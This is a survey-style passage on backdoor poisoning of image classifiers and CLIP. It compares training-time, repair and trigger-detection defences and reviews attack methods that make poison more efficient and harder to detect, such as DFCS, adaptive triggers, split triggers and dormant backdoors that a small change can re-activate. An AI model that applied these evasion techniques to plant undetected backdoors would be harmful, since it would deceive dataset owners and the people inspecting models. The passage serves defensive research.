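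One measurement of uncertainty is unreliable. Late in training the model is confident about nearly everything, and scores fluctuate from one epoch to the next. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore average over T epochs:

cumulative entropy of x = (1/T) × Σₜ Hₜ(x)

Hₜ(x) is the entropy of the model's prediction for sample x in epoch t. It is rescaled in every epoch so that the most certain prediction scores 0 and the least certain scores 1.

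After ten epochs of warm-up, the defender sets the size of the coreset by counting the samples whose cumulative entropy is above the average for correctly classified ones. In each of the forty selection epochs that follow, the model trains normally on all the data and then trains again on its more uncertain samples with softened labels. With the default setting and ten classes, the label "bird" becomes 19% bird and 9% each of the other nine classes. The softened labels keep the model uncertain about difficult clean pictures. Most poisoned pictures don't get softened labels, because the model already classifies them with confidence. Finally, the defender trains a new model from scratch on the coreset, which consists of the samples with the highest cumulative entropy.

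On CIFAR-10, the coresets held about 55% of the images. Discarding the rest barely reduced accuracy, which averaged 94.38%, compared with 94.41% without a defence. The whole procedure took about as long as ordinary training. With 5% of the data poisoned, attack success averaged 1.8% over eight attacks.

The worst result, 5.7% attack success, was against Adaptive Blend, which Qi and colleagues designed so that poisoned and clean samples would not form separate groups in latent space. Roughly 150 of its 2,500 poisoned images got into the coreset. Nearly 60 WaNet images also got in, but attack success was only 0.9%. These cases support the claim that a defence can tolerate missed samples, but they don't establish a number that is safe for every trigger.

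The lowest poisoning rate in the ABCS tests was 1%, or 500 images. At this rate, attack success remained below 5%, although the model learned the trigger more slowly and the risk of admitting poisoned samples rose slightly.

An attacker can also deliberately slow the learning of the backdoor. Zhao and Wressnegger did this by giving random labels to some of the poisoned samples, which makes the trigger a less reliable clue. With IAB, an attack that generates a different trigger for every image, randomising a tenth of the labels gave 99% attack success without the defence and 6% with it. Randomising half of them gave 71% and 30%. The extra randomisation weakened the undefended attack but raised the share of its success that survived the defence from 0.06 to 0.42.

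### A branch to throw away

A defender can also leave all the poisoned samples in the dataset and control which part of the network learns the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a short side branch that runs from the image straight to the final classifier. The branch has only two or three blocks of layers, so it can learn a simple cue such as a trigger but very little about complex content such as what a bird looks like. The defender deletes the branch after training.

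Zhu and colleagues measured the size of the error signals that drive learning in the main network and the side branch. The signals were equal at the start. Within six epochs, the signal from BadNets samples was more than 20 times as large in the side branch as in the main network, and the signal from SIG samples was over 1,000 times as large. For clean samples, the ratio stayed near one.

This advantage wouldn't last, because the main network would eventually learn the trigger too. The training objective therefore penalises the branches for having similar representations or predictions. It also rewards the side branch for continuing in its current direction and keeps the main network away from that direction.

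During training, the network's output is a weighted mixture of the two branches' predictions. With H for the entropy of a branch's prediction, the main network's weight is

H(main) / (H(main) + H(side))

The defence gives more weight to the less certain branch, so the main network has to learn easy clean images even when the side branch has already learned them. With equal, fixed weights, the defence still stopped BadNets, but accuracy on a small network was 82% instead of 90%.

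Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the defence reduced average attack success from 94.5% to 0.44%, while accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. Zhu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 50% and report attack success near zero in most cases. They left two clean-label attacks, SIG and the label-consistent attack, out of the 1% test because these hardly work at that rate. They also fine-tuned a large model on ImageNet data with 1% poison, where the defence reduced attack success from 97% to 1.3%. One per cent of ImageNet is nearly 13,000 images, so this result does not show whether the defence works against a handful of poisoned samples.

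The defence is sensitive to the size of the side branch. On the small network, WaNet's attack success rate was 1.3% when the branch had two blocks, but 82% with one block and 80% with three. Zhu and colleagues suggest adjusting the branch when a new attack appears, but defenders who don't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so they can't tell which size is right.

Some damage here may also not show up in a low attack success rate. In one case that Zhu and colleagues examine, the main network assigned a poisoned image, with almost complete confidence, to a class that was neither the correct one nor the target. Such errors would lower robust accuracy, which the paper does not report.

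In Cluster Segregation Concealment, also from 2026, the defender relabels the samples identified as poisoned as members of an extra, virtual class and fine-tunes the final classifier, so that the trigger leads to that class instead of the attacker's target class. Across twelve attacks and four datasets, average attack success fell to near zero with little loss of accuracy. The method still has to find some of the poisoned samples first, but missing one should matter less than it would for a defence that only detects poison, because the missed sample carries the same trigger as the relabelled ones.

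### The same defence in different studies

Three studies tested some of these defences on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The table gives average attack success after each defence.

| Defence | Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025 (10% poison, six attacks) | Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026 (5% poison, eight attacks) | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 (10% poison by default, ten attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 11.2% | 25.6% | 28.2% |
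| DBD | 73.0% | 28.7% | 21.2% |
| HARVEY | 0.85% | 15.3% | not tested |
| ABCS | not tested | 1.8% | not tested |
| Decoy shortcut | not tested | not tested | 0.44% |

HARVEY, ABCS and the decoy shortcut each have the best average in the study that introduced them. HARVEY did worse in a later study because of new attacks, not the lower poisoning rate, since it still held the five attacks common to both studies to a success rate of about 2% or less. Among the new attacks, Adaptive Blend succeeded 75% of the time. Another, with a smooth, low-frequency trigger, averaged 40%, but its results varied so widely over five runs that HARVEY must have failed completely in some and worked in others. The two newest defences have not yet been tested against several years of later attacks.

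DBD's results are harder to explain. Against Blended, it left an attack success rate of 99.9% in the first study, 7% in the second and 4% in the third. The poisoning rate can't be the whole reason, because the first and third studies both used 10%. These differences between implementations are larger than most of the improvements over earlier defences that papers report.

### Repairing a trained model

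Sometimes the defender receives a finished model or discovers the problem too late to retrain it. Repair methods search for a property that separates the backdoor from the model's ordinary abilities, and most need some trusted images.

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that respond least to clean images, on the theory that some of them respond only to the trigger. The defender then trains the model a little more on clean images to restore lost accuracy. Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) needs no images. It calculates from the weights how strongly each channel can amplify a small change in its input, and removes channels whose amplification is far above the average for their layer, because a small trigger needs strong amplification to override the rest of the picture.

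Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) first raises the model's error on a few clean images so that the model can no longer do its ordinary task. The backdoor largely survives, since those images don't contain the trigger. RNP then tries to restore the ordinary task by adjusting how much each filter contributes, and prunes the filters that this adjustment suppresses.

Neural attention distillation (NAD) repairs a backdoored model through further training, without removing samples or neurons. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, which weakens the backdoor. The defender then trains the original model to match the attention maps of this copy, which record where in a picture the intermediate layers respond most. The method assumes that the trigger draws attention to places where a clean model would not look.

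I-BAU relies on the trigger being a single change that fools the model on almost any image. It searches for such a change, δ, and trains the model to resist it:

minimise over w, the maximum over small δ, of the average loss of f_w(x + δ) on clean images x with their true labels

Here w denotes the model's weights. The defender doesn't need to recover the exact trigger if resistance to the worst-case δ also gives resistance to that trigger.

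FT-SAM repairs a backdoored model by changing its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images hardly affects the neurons that the backdoor uses, because those images produce only small updates to them. FT-SAM trains the model to keep its loss low even under the small weight change that would raise it most. This moves the weights further than ordinary fine-tuning does and shrinks the unusually large ones that backdoors tend to rely on.

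In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, fine-pruning left an average attack success rate of 21% and NAD left 10%. Both used trusted images equal to 5% of the dataset. NAD lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 88.6%. On CIFAR-100, NAD left an average attack success rate of 1.4% but lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points.

Later repair methods lose less accuracy. Zhao and Wressnegger tested SAU, which also searches for harmful changes to the input and trains the model to resist them. Against four attacks, it left attack success between 0.5% and 2.7% and accuracy between 91.6% and 94.9%. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) penalises shifts of the model's activations towards the trigger and extends repair to semantic triggers, which are ordinary features of a scene.

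The need for trusted images is the weak point of most repair methods, as it was for SCR. ABL, DBD, HARVEY, ABCS and the decoy shortcut don't need any. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2025) also avoid them in *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense*, arguing that privacy rules and scarce data often make them impossible to get.

### Looking for a trigger in the model

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, tests whether a model has a backdoor, which can help a defender decide whether to repair it. For each class, such as "bird", it estimates how much of an image one would have to change to make the model assign every image to that class. This amount should be similar across classes in a clean model, but much smaller for the target class in a backdoored one, because the trigger is a shortcut to that class.

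For each label t, the defender searches for a mask m, which says how strongly to change each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which says what to change it to. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The search minimises the model's loss for predicting t on many clean images altered in this way, plus a penalty on the mask:

minimise over m and Δ: Σₓ loss(f(x′), t) + λ |m|

|m| is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how much weight it gets. The result is the smallest patch found that forces label t.

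The anomaly index then measures how far each mask's size lies from the median:

anomaly index of t = | |mₜ| − median | / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a mask's size from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. A mask smaller than the median with an index above 2 marks the model as backdoored, since fewer than 5% of ordinary values should lie that far out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the median size is 100 and the MAD is 6. A mask of size 85 then scores 1.7 and passes, while one of size 30 scores 7.9 and is flagged.

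The penalty on the mask is meant for small triggers. The true mask for Blended covers the whole image, though faintly, so the search may find nothing unusual. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an alternative that searches for an image perturbation for each pair of source and target classes. CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs, and CIFAR-100 has 9,900.

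MM-BD makes no assumption about the trigger's shape and needs no clean images. For each class, it starts from random input and searches for the input that gives that class the largest lead over the next-highest class in the model's output. Training on a trigger tends to inflate this lead for the target class. MM-BD compares the largest of these leads with the distribution of the others and reports a backdoor if chance is unlikely to explain its size.

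Older defences such as fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse remain the usual reference points. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) lists both as representative, but notes that such methods don't carry over directly to models that learn to group images without labels. Inspection can also miss a backdoor if it happens before the model is compressed. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses backdoors that stay inactive until someone compresses the model.

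### Repaired models can keep a dormant backdoor

The main objection to repair is that it may disable the trigger without removing the backdoor. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (NeurIPS 2024) introduced a "backdoor existence coefficient" to measure how much of the original backdoor a repaired model retains. Models repaired by existing methods still contained the backdoor, even when attacks on them rarely succeeded. Small changes to the original trigger could make it work again, even when the attacker could only query the model. The results covered image classifiers and CLIP, a model that connects images with text.

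This weakens the evidence from every repair test that measures attack success with the original trigger alone. If attack success on a repaired model is 1%, the model may have forgotten the trigger, or it may still respond to a slightly different one. The re-activation result does not quite prove the second, because small, carefully calculated changes to an input can also fool models that never had a backdoor. The coefficient helps by providing evidence from inside the model that part of the original backdoor remains.

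One reply is to prevent the backdoor from forming. Zhu and colleagues argue for training-time defences because an established backdoor is hard to erase. This argument is strongest for methods such as HARVEY and ABCS, which train the final model from scratch on almost no poisoned samples. It is weaker for ABL, whose model learns the backdoor and then unlearns it, much as in a repair. The decoy shortcut falls in between. Its main network trains on all the poisoned samples, and a near-zero success rate with the original trigger doesn't rule out a dormant response.

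### What the choice of samples could change

Of these assumptions, fast learning depends most on which samples the attacker poisons. ABL, HARVEY, ABCS and the decoy shortcut all need the model to learn the trigger before it learns most clean features. If the attacker picks pictures that are hard to classify, the model may stay uncertain about them for longer. ABCS admits a little more than half of the dataset, so a poisoned sample can get in if the model is about as uncertain about it as about a typical clean one. But a hard picture can also make the model rely on the trigger, as Turner and colleagues intended when they distorted their images, and the model would then learn the trigger sooner. When Zhao and Wressnegger tested their defence against an attacker who picks high-entropy images, it became less effective but still worked.

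Careful selection can also reduce the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs, and ABL would suffer most from this because it always isolates 1% of the data. If 50 well-chosen images are enough to install a backdoor in a model trained on CIFAR-10, at least 450 of the 500 isolated images are clean, and the defender makes the model unlearn those as well. HARVEY's first set of suspects would contain 25,000 images, at most 50 of them poisoned, which is a poor starting set for a model that is supposed to specialise in the trigger. The main CIFAR-10 tests of these defences all used more than 50 poisoned images.

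DBD detects poisoned samples by their wrong labels, so the samples' original class matters more than their difficulty. If the target class is "bird" and an attacker poisons only images of real birds, the labels are all correct and DBD loses that signal.

The pruning methods assume that the backdoor largely uses neurons that the main task does not need. The choice of samples might undermine this assumption if it led the model to combine the trigger with natural features, because removing the shared neurons would then reduce accuracy. An early version of Qi and colleagues' *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) describes such a connection between the backdoor and the main task as a goal for attackers.

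I-BAU, Neural Cleanse and MM-BD do not examine the training samples. They depend on properties of the trigger, such as its size, and on how strongly the trained model responds to it. As with the use-time detectors, sample selection can affect these defences only through that response. A stronger response helps the defender, because Neural Cleanse would need a smaller mask to force the label and MM-BD would find a larger margin for the target class.

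## The case that fewer, better-chosen samples are harder to find

Most of the defences described so far were tested against hundreds or thousands of poisoned images. The usual argument for sample selection is that an attacker who could install the same backdoor with far fewer would leave less for a detector to find or a person to come across by chance. There is good experimental evidence that some poisoned samples contribute much more than others, so an attacker can drop many of the rest. The argument also requires a smaller poison set to be harder to find. This sounds obvious, and most papers that propose selection rules assume it.

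### Most poisoned samples add little

During ordinary training, a network classifies some images correctly early on and keeps doing so, but it gets others right, then wrong again, and has to relearn them. Each change from right to wrong is called a forgetting event. The images that a network forgets tend to have more influence on the boundary it learns between classes. Xia and colleagues wanted to know whether the same was true of poisoned images.

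One experiment used a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10 with the Blended trigger and a poison set 5% as large as the clean data. The network never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned images after learning them. It forgot 17.0% once and 16.9% at least twice.

They then removed growing shares of the poison and measured attack success. Success fell from the start when they removed images at random. When they removed the least-forgotten images first, it hardly changed until 40% of the poison was gone, fell slightly between 40% and 60%, and then fell quickly. The model had never forgotten any of the images in the first 60% removed, so the decline between 40% and 60% shows that never-forgotten images contribute something, although an attacker can do without many of them.

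Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a smaller network in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, an extended version of the same work. The network never forgot roughly 62% of the poisoned images. Removing the most-forgotten images first damaged the attack more than removing images at random.

As the poison set grew, the number of valuable samples, those the model forgot more than once, stayed about the same. Nearly all the growth was in images the model learned and retained. Xia and colleagues think this happens because a trigger is so easy to learn that, once there are enough examples, the model picks it up quickly and the differences between samples disappear.

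### How much selection saves

Xia and colleagues' Filtering-and-Updating Strategy (FUS) favours images with many forgetting events and refines its selection over ten rounds of training. It matched the success of random selection with 47% to 75% as many poisoned images on CIFAR-10, and 68% to 74% as many on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Both experiments used the Blended trigger and assumed that the attacker knew the victim's network and training settings. When the victim used different ones, FUS needed 41% to 86% as many poisoned images as random selection on CIFAR-10 and 51% to 91% as many on ImageNet-10.

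These figures compare the best of three FUS runs with the best of 30 random ones. Each FUS run involves about ten times as much training, so these numbers give both attackers the same computing time. The 30 draws give random selection more chances of a lucky set, so the saving from FUS over a typical random set would probably be larger.

However, at a fixed amount of poison, FUS raised attack success on CIFAR-10 by only two to five percentage points. A large saving in samples corresponds to such a small gain because attack success levels off as the attacker adds poison. In a control test by Xia and colleagues, a version of the method that replaced its whole selection in every round, and so amounted to random choice, succeeded 96.3% of the time with 3% poison and 97.0% with 3.5%. The normal version reached 96.6% with 1.5%, about half as much.

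The same control test weakens the argument about stealth. With 1.5% poison, the attack with randomly chosen samples still succeeded 93.2% of the time. An attacker worried about detection could therefore halve the poison without any selection rule and lose about three percentage points in success rate.

FUS tends to choose images from classes that resemble the target. In Li, Xia and colleagues' tests with "truck" as the target class, 18.8% of the images it chose were automobiles, compared with about 10% if the classes were evenly represented. The method's advantage comes from the particular images it chooses rather than their mix of classes, because random images with the same mix did no better than ordinary random images.

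Xia and colleagues write that needing fewer samples makes the attack stealthier, but they did not test any defences. In the extended version, Li, Xia and colleagues tested a pruning method that used 50 clean images, and found that backdoors built from selected samples survived it better than those built from random ones. Pruning does not search for poisoned samples, so this result is not evidence about whether selected samples are harder to find.

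### Other signals of a useful sample

Counting forgetting events is slow because the attacker has to train a model on poisoned data repeatedly. Later methods use signals that need less computation. Li, Xia and colleagues used the curvature of the loss, meaning how much the slope of the model's error changes when the trigger is added to an image. The images that FUS chooses have unusually low curvature. But poisoning the 500 images with the lowest curvature produced a weaker attack than poisoning 500 random images. Poisoning 500 images picked at random from the 5,000 with the lowest curvature produced a stronger attack than either fully random choice or FUS.

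They attribute this to a lack of diversity. The images at the very bottom of the ranking resemble one another, so the model learns the trigger from too narrow a range of pictures.

FUS++, an improved version of FUS, uses curvature to narrow the field before counting forgetting events. It needed 50% to 65% fewer samples than random choice when the attacker knew the victim's training settings, and about 20% to 60% fewer otherwise. But at a 1% poisoning rate, FUS++ and FUS both averaged 92.3% attack success across sixteen combinations of network and training settings, against 87.1% for random choice. The main improvement over FUS was speed, since FUS++ needed two rounds of search instead of fifteen. The benefit was also much smaller outside images. For news articles with a single inserted word as the trigger, FUS++ raised attack success by about one percentage point.

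The best samples to poison depend partly on the trigger. Images chosen for a Hello Kitty overlay also worked well with other triggers, but images chosen for a picture of a rainbow-coloured tube did not. A defender therefore can't draw up one list of risky images and check only those.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, found a similar pattern when they ranked images by how little the trigger changed their representation in a pretrained network. Poisoning the 500 images that changed least made a weaker attack than poisoning random ones, while poisoning a random 500 from the 5,000 that changed least made a stronger one. Their method, PFS, combines this measure with random choice and needs no trial attack.

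Another weakness of trial attacks is that they measure how useful a sample is to the attacker's surrogate model, not to the victim's. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this with the Blended trigger and 1% poison on CIFAR-10. When the victim used the same network and settings as the surrogate, FUS reached 91.1% success, PFS 88.3% and random choice 82.7%. When the victim switched to a ResNet-18 and stopped cropping and flipping the training images, FUS reached 88.5%, PFS 92.3% and random choice 81.4%. The mismatch reduced the advantage of FUS over random choice from about eight percentage points to seven and left it below PFS.

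Many comparisons include two other rules. The RD score measures how far the model's output for an image is from the target class and ranks the most distant images highest. HFE scores images by their high-frequency energy, which reflects fine detail such as edges and texture.

Wei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks*, examined very faint triggers. With 1% poison on ImageNet-10, halving the strength of a patch trigger cut the success of FUS and RD by more than 40%. The backdoor still worked on pictures from some classes but mostly failed on others, and the selected samples came disproportionately from a few classes.

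The IFS method estimates each sample's influence, which is how much adding the trigger to that sample would reduce the model's error on triggered test images. It then takes equal numbers of samples from every class. With a very faint Blended trigger, IFS succeeded 57.5% of the time and FUS 49.5%. The success rate of IFS exceeded 50% on every class, while that of FUS stayed below 30% on several.

In a separate experiment, both parts of the method helped. Ranking all the images by influence gave 64.5% success. Requiring equal numbers from each class raised this to 67.3%. Considering only the images most typical of their class instead raised it to 68.9%, and doing both raised it to 70.9%. The main experiments include no defence. A fainter trigger should be harder for a person to see whether the samples are chosen carefully or at random.

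All of these signals estimate how much a sample helps the attack, not how much it stands out to a detector, and they lead to different choices of images. FUS draws more heavily on classes that resemble the target, which might place poisoned samples closer to clean ones in latent space. RD favours images far from the target, which might place them further away. If selected samples are harder to find, the only explanation that applies to all the methods is that they use fewer poisoned samples.

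### An attack with twenty images

The most extreme reduction so far comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues in *Diversity Matters* (August 2026). They argue that scoring images one at a time wastes poisoned samples when only a few can be used, because the top-ranked images may be near-duplicates. Their method, Distributional Feature Coverage Sample Selection (DFCS), looks for images that together represent the whole range of candidates. It measures similarity with a public, pretrained image model, so the attacker does not need to know anything about the victim's network or choose the trigger first.

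They poisoned 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and changed their labels. The table shows average attack success over five runs.

| Selection rule | What it looks for | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | nothing | 81.2% | 87.3% |
| HFE | fine detail in the image | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| PFS | little change when the trigger is added, plus diversity | 85.7% | 93.7% |
| FUS | forgetting events | 86.1% | 88.4% |
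| IFS | influence, balanced across classes | 86.2% | 89.4% |
| RD | distance from the target class | 91.1% | 92.8% |
| DFCS | coverage of the data | 98.3% | 96.4% |

For BadNets, the results of most rules varied by about four or five percentage points between runs, so the order of HFE, PFS, FUS and IFS means little. DFCS's lead is clearer because its results varied by less than one point. It also had the highest average on two other datasets, with 23 to 150 poisoned images. The largest gain was on Imagenette, another ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the BadNets attack succeeded 68% of the time with 23 images chosen at random and 96% with 23 chosen by DFCS.

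Several control experiments support the explanation. Random images with the same mix of classes as the DFCS set did eleven percentage points worse. A variant designed to leave no image far from a chosen one favoured outliers as a result, and reached only about 51%. The useful sets covered the common kinds of image rather than outliers.

The advantage depends somewhat on the victim. DFCS reached about 90% against a small transformer, a different type of network, and between 86% and 92% when the victim trained with Adam, another common training algorithm. With "frog" as the target class, DFCS reached about 89%, compared with 70% for RD and 45% for random choice. A defender who assumed random poisoning would badly underestimate the threat to that class.

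It is much less clear whether defences can find these 20 images. Yang, Chen and colleagues say in one sentence that they also evaluated the BadNets attack under Neural Cleanse, Beatrix and MM-BD with fixed settings, and leave the details to an appendix. The main text doesn't report detection rates or attack success after a defence. Its conclusions are about attack strength, and it lists broader tests against defences as future work.

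The three defences would also test for different things, since only Beatrix checks individual samples. Even if Beatrix failed against the selected images, that would be evidence about selection only if it did better against 20 random images.

The attacks also worked fairly reliably with very few poisoned images without selection. With twenty random images, BadNets succeeded 81% of the time and Blended 87%. Selection made the attacks very reliable, but an attacker willing to accept the lower success rates could have used just as few images without it.

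### From fewer to harder to find

"Harder to find" can mean several things, and the number of poisoned samples affects each differently. The table below compares three cases on CIFAR-10. The first has 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the data. The second has 235, based on the largest saving Xia and colleagues reported when the attacker knows the victim's settings. The third has 20, as in the DFCS test. The last two columns assume an excellent detector that flags every poisoned image and 2% of the clean ones.

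| Poisoned images | Share of the images labelled with the target class | Chance that 100 images picked at random include a poisoned one | Clean images flagged | Share of flagged images that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% | 63% | 990 | 34% |
| 235 | 4.5% | 38% | 995 | 19% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 4% | 1,000 | 2% |

Fewer poisoned images are clearly harder for people to find in spot checks. A dirty-label attacker relies mainly on nobody looking at the mislabelled images. A person who checks 100 images will probably see a poisoned one if the dataset contains 500 of them, but will almost certainly see none if it contains 20.

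It is also true for identification. With 20 poisoned images, the perfect detector in the example returns a list of 1,020 suspects, of which 1,000 are innocent. In symbols, with TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates and p for the poisoned share of the dataset, the share of flagged images that are really poisoned is

(TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

When p is tiny, most of the images that even a good detector flags are false alarms. An investigator trying to find out which contributor tampered with the data would have to examine about 51 flagged images for each poisoned one. The investigator might not even be able to tell from the list that an attack took place, because the same detector would flag 1,000 images in a clean dataset. Some detectors avoid this last problem. SCR, for example, removed nothing from clean datasets.

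A defender who deletes every flagged image is in a much better position. This removes all 20 poisoned images along with the 1,000 false alarms, which make up 2% of the clean images, about the same share as when there are 500 poisoned images. Even if all the false alarms were in the target class, the SCR tests suggest that accuracy on that class would drop by only a few percentage points. The defender could also accept more false alarms to catch more poison, as Khaddaj and colleagues did.

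For this defender, then, a small number of poisoned samples is a problem only if it lowers the true positive rate. This can happen when a detector needs a group of poisoned samples to find a pattern. For example, spectral signatures failed against 125 randomly chosen images in Hayase and colleagues' tests, so a small number can defeat a detector even without careful selection.

The size of the reduction matters. At its best, FUS cuts the poisoned share of the target class from 9.1% to 4.5%, close to the 5% at which spectral signatures still worked in the earlier invented example. The 20-image attack has a poisoned share of 0.4%, far below any share in the main tests of SCR or the coreset defence.

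A small attack also has fewer samples to lose. A detector must catch 96% of 500 poisoned images to reduce them to 20, and 20 random images can still be enough for an 81% success rate. If the attack starts with 20 images, a detector that catches only half of them leaves ten. Using fewer samples therefore helps the attacker only if it lowers the detector's true positive rate enough to make up for the smaller starting number.

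The detection rate may not fall for every method, since Khaddaj and colleagues' detector might find highly influential samples more easily. Settling this would require testing the same detectors on selected and random sets of the same size, and none of the experiments described in this section does this.

### Harder to detect, easier to repair

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison: Undetectability versus Robustness in Data Poisoning Attacks* (unrelated to the 2026 language-model study with a similar title), argue that an attacker must both hide a backdoor and ensure that it survives if the defender repairs the model as a precaution. They claim that these aims conflict because using less poison makes the backdoor harder to detect but easier to remove.

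To test this, they trained models with different numbers of poisoned images and measured detection and repair separately. Their detector examines trained models and does not search for poisoned samples. It improves on Neural Cleanse, which often finds a pattern that fools the model but is unrelated to the attack. In one case, the pattern that made a CIFAR-10 model predict "airplane" looked like an aeroplane. The new detector first repairs a copy of the model, then searches for a pattern that fools the original but not the copy. Natural weaknesses should affect both models, so a pattern that fools only the original is more likely to be the trigger.

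They scored detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

With a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, five poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 69% and a detection AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. With twenty images, the success rate was 99% and the AUC was 0.80. This is the most direct evidence that an attack with less poison can be harder to detect, though the five-image attack also succeeded less often.

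For the 20-image result, Lukas and Kerschbaum drew the images at random and reached 99%, slightly more than DFCS reached with 20 carefully selected images. They used a different patch, a tiny picture of an apple. Details of the trigger and the training can therefore matter at least as much as the choice of samples. Given the 69% figure, a detector that removes 15 of 20 poisoned images may still leave a dangerous backdoor.

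For repair, they gave the defender trusted images equal to 1% of the training set (500 for CIFAR-10). Their method continues training on these images while pushing the model's latent representations away from their old positions and keeping its weights close to their old values. Clean images should keep their correct labels as they move, while the trigger, which appears in none of the trusted images, should lose its connection with the target class. They counted a model as repaired if attack success fell to 5% or less, and stopped if accuracy dropped by more than two percentage points.

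Repairing a model lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point when it had been poisoned with 10 images, and by nearly two when it had been poisoned with 2,000. Using 200 times as much poison added only about one point to the loss, so the trade-off on CIFAR-10 is real but slight. The repair also worked within the limit against all six published attacks tested on CIFAR-10, including Qi and colleagues' two adaptive ones, and left attack success at 4% or less.

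The contrast was sharper in larger models. On ImageNet, where the defender again had 1% of the data, the repair failed against the clean-label attack with the most poison but worked against two versions with less poison. Fully repairing CLIP, the image-and-text model, sometimes removed up to 8% of its accuracy, although detecting its backdoors was easier.

Lukas and Kerschbaum found no existing data-poisoning attack that was both undetectable and robust. They then designed an attack to resist their own defence. The attacker splits the trigger into pieces, trains the model on each piece separately and presents several together to activate the backdoor. This attack still succeeded at least 35% of the time after repair, but it was easy to detect. The set-up favours the defender in two ways. They tuned every defence on a BadNets attack, the same attack used in their main experiments, and they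 measured success after repair with the original trigger, which can miss a dormant backdoor.

They varied the number of poisoned images but not how the attacker chose them, so their results apply to selected samples only by inference. Suppose five selected images were as effective as 20 random ones. If detectability depends on the number of samples, the attacker would get 99% success with a detection AUC near 0.56. If it depends on how well the model has learned the trigger, the AUC would be near 0.80, and selection would not have made the attack harder to detect.

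Their data offer some support for each possibility. Once the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded almost every time, adding more poison made it little easier to detect. This suggests that the detector responds to how well the model has learned the trigger. But a clean-label version of the attack needed 750 images to reach 60% success, and the detector's AUC against it was 0.81. Against the five-image attack, which was slightly more successful, the AUC was only 0.56. Either the number of samples also matters, or clean-label poisoning changes the model in a way that is easier to detect.

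Repair, by contrast, became harder as the number of poisoned images rose from 100 to 2,000, even though 50 were already enough for 100% attack success. This suggests that extra samples can make a backdoor harder to remove even when they no longer improve the attack. These may be the same kind of sample that selection removes. Images that a model learns early and never forgets look redundant when judged only by attack success on an undefended model, but they could keep the backdoor working after a repair.

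## The case that samples near the decision boundary are harder to detect

A smaller poison set gives a detector fewer samples to find, but each may still stand out. Choosing samples near the decision boundary could make each one harder to detect. If an attacker picks images that a model already comes close to classifying as the target class, their representations may end up among those of the clean target images, and a detector that looks for a separate group would then find little. In the earlier variance calculation, this would reduce the distance d between the groups instead of the poisoned fraction e.

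### Latent separation is not inevitable

By 2022, several of the best-known detectors relied on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples of the target class form distinct groups. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who controls only part of the training data could prevent this separation. Six existing attacks all produced it, with silhouette scores between 0.26 and 0.47, where 0 means the groups overlap completely and 1 means they are far apart.

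Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons for the gap. A backdoored model responds so strongly to the trigger that the response outweighs everything else in the picture. The model also learns the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the features it uses for ordinary images. Their two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, counter both effects. Some of the images with the trigger keep their correct labels, so the trigger alone doesn't reliably indicate the target class and the model has to use the rest of the picture too. The triggers in the training images are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later. This scatters the poisoned samples in latent space and keeps the attack effective despite the correctly labelled images. The silhouette scores fell to 0.11 and 0.09.

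The table shows the share of 150 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images that each of four detectors found. SCAn, the only one not described earlier, separates what is typical of a class from the ordinary variation within it and tests whether the class contains two groups.

| Detector | Blended | Adaptive-Blend | BadNets | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
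| Activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 99.1% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 100% | 0% |

Activation clustering and SCAn missed the ordinary Blended attack as well as Adaptive-Blend, so their failures are not evidence that Adaptive-Blend is harder to detect. SPECTRE gives the clearest comparison. Cleaning the data with it cut the ordinary attack's success rate from 89.0% to 5.7%, but cut Adaptive-Blend's only from 76.5% to 69.0%.

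Using less poison did not have the same effect. When Qi and colleagues cut the ordinary Blended attack to 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE still found 84% of them. Both changes in Adaptive-Blend also made the poison harder to detect. SPECTRE found 67% of it when the attack left out the correctly labelled images, and 28% when the attack used the ordinary trigger throughout.

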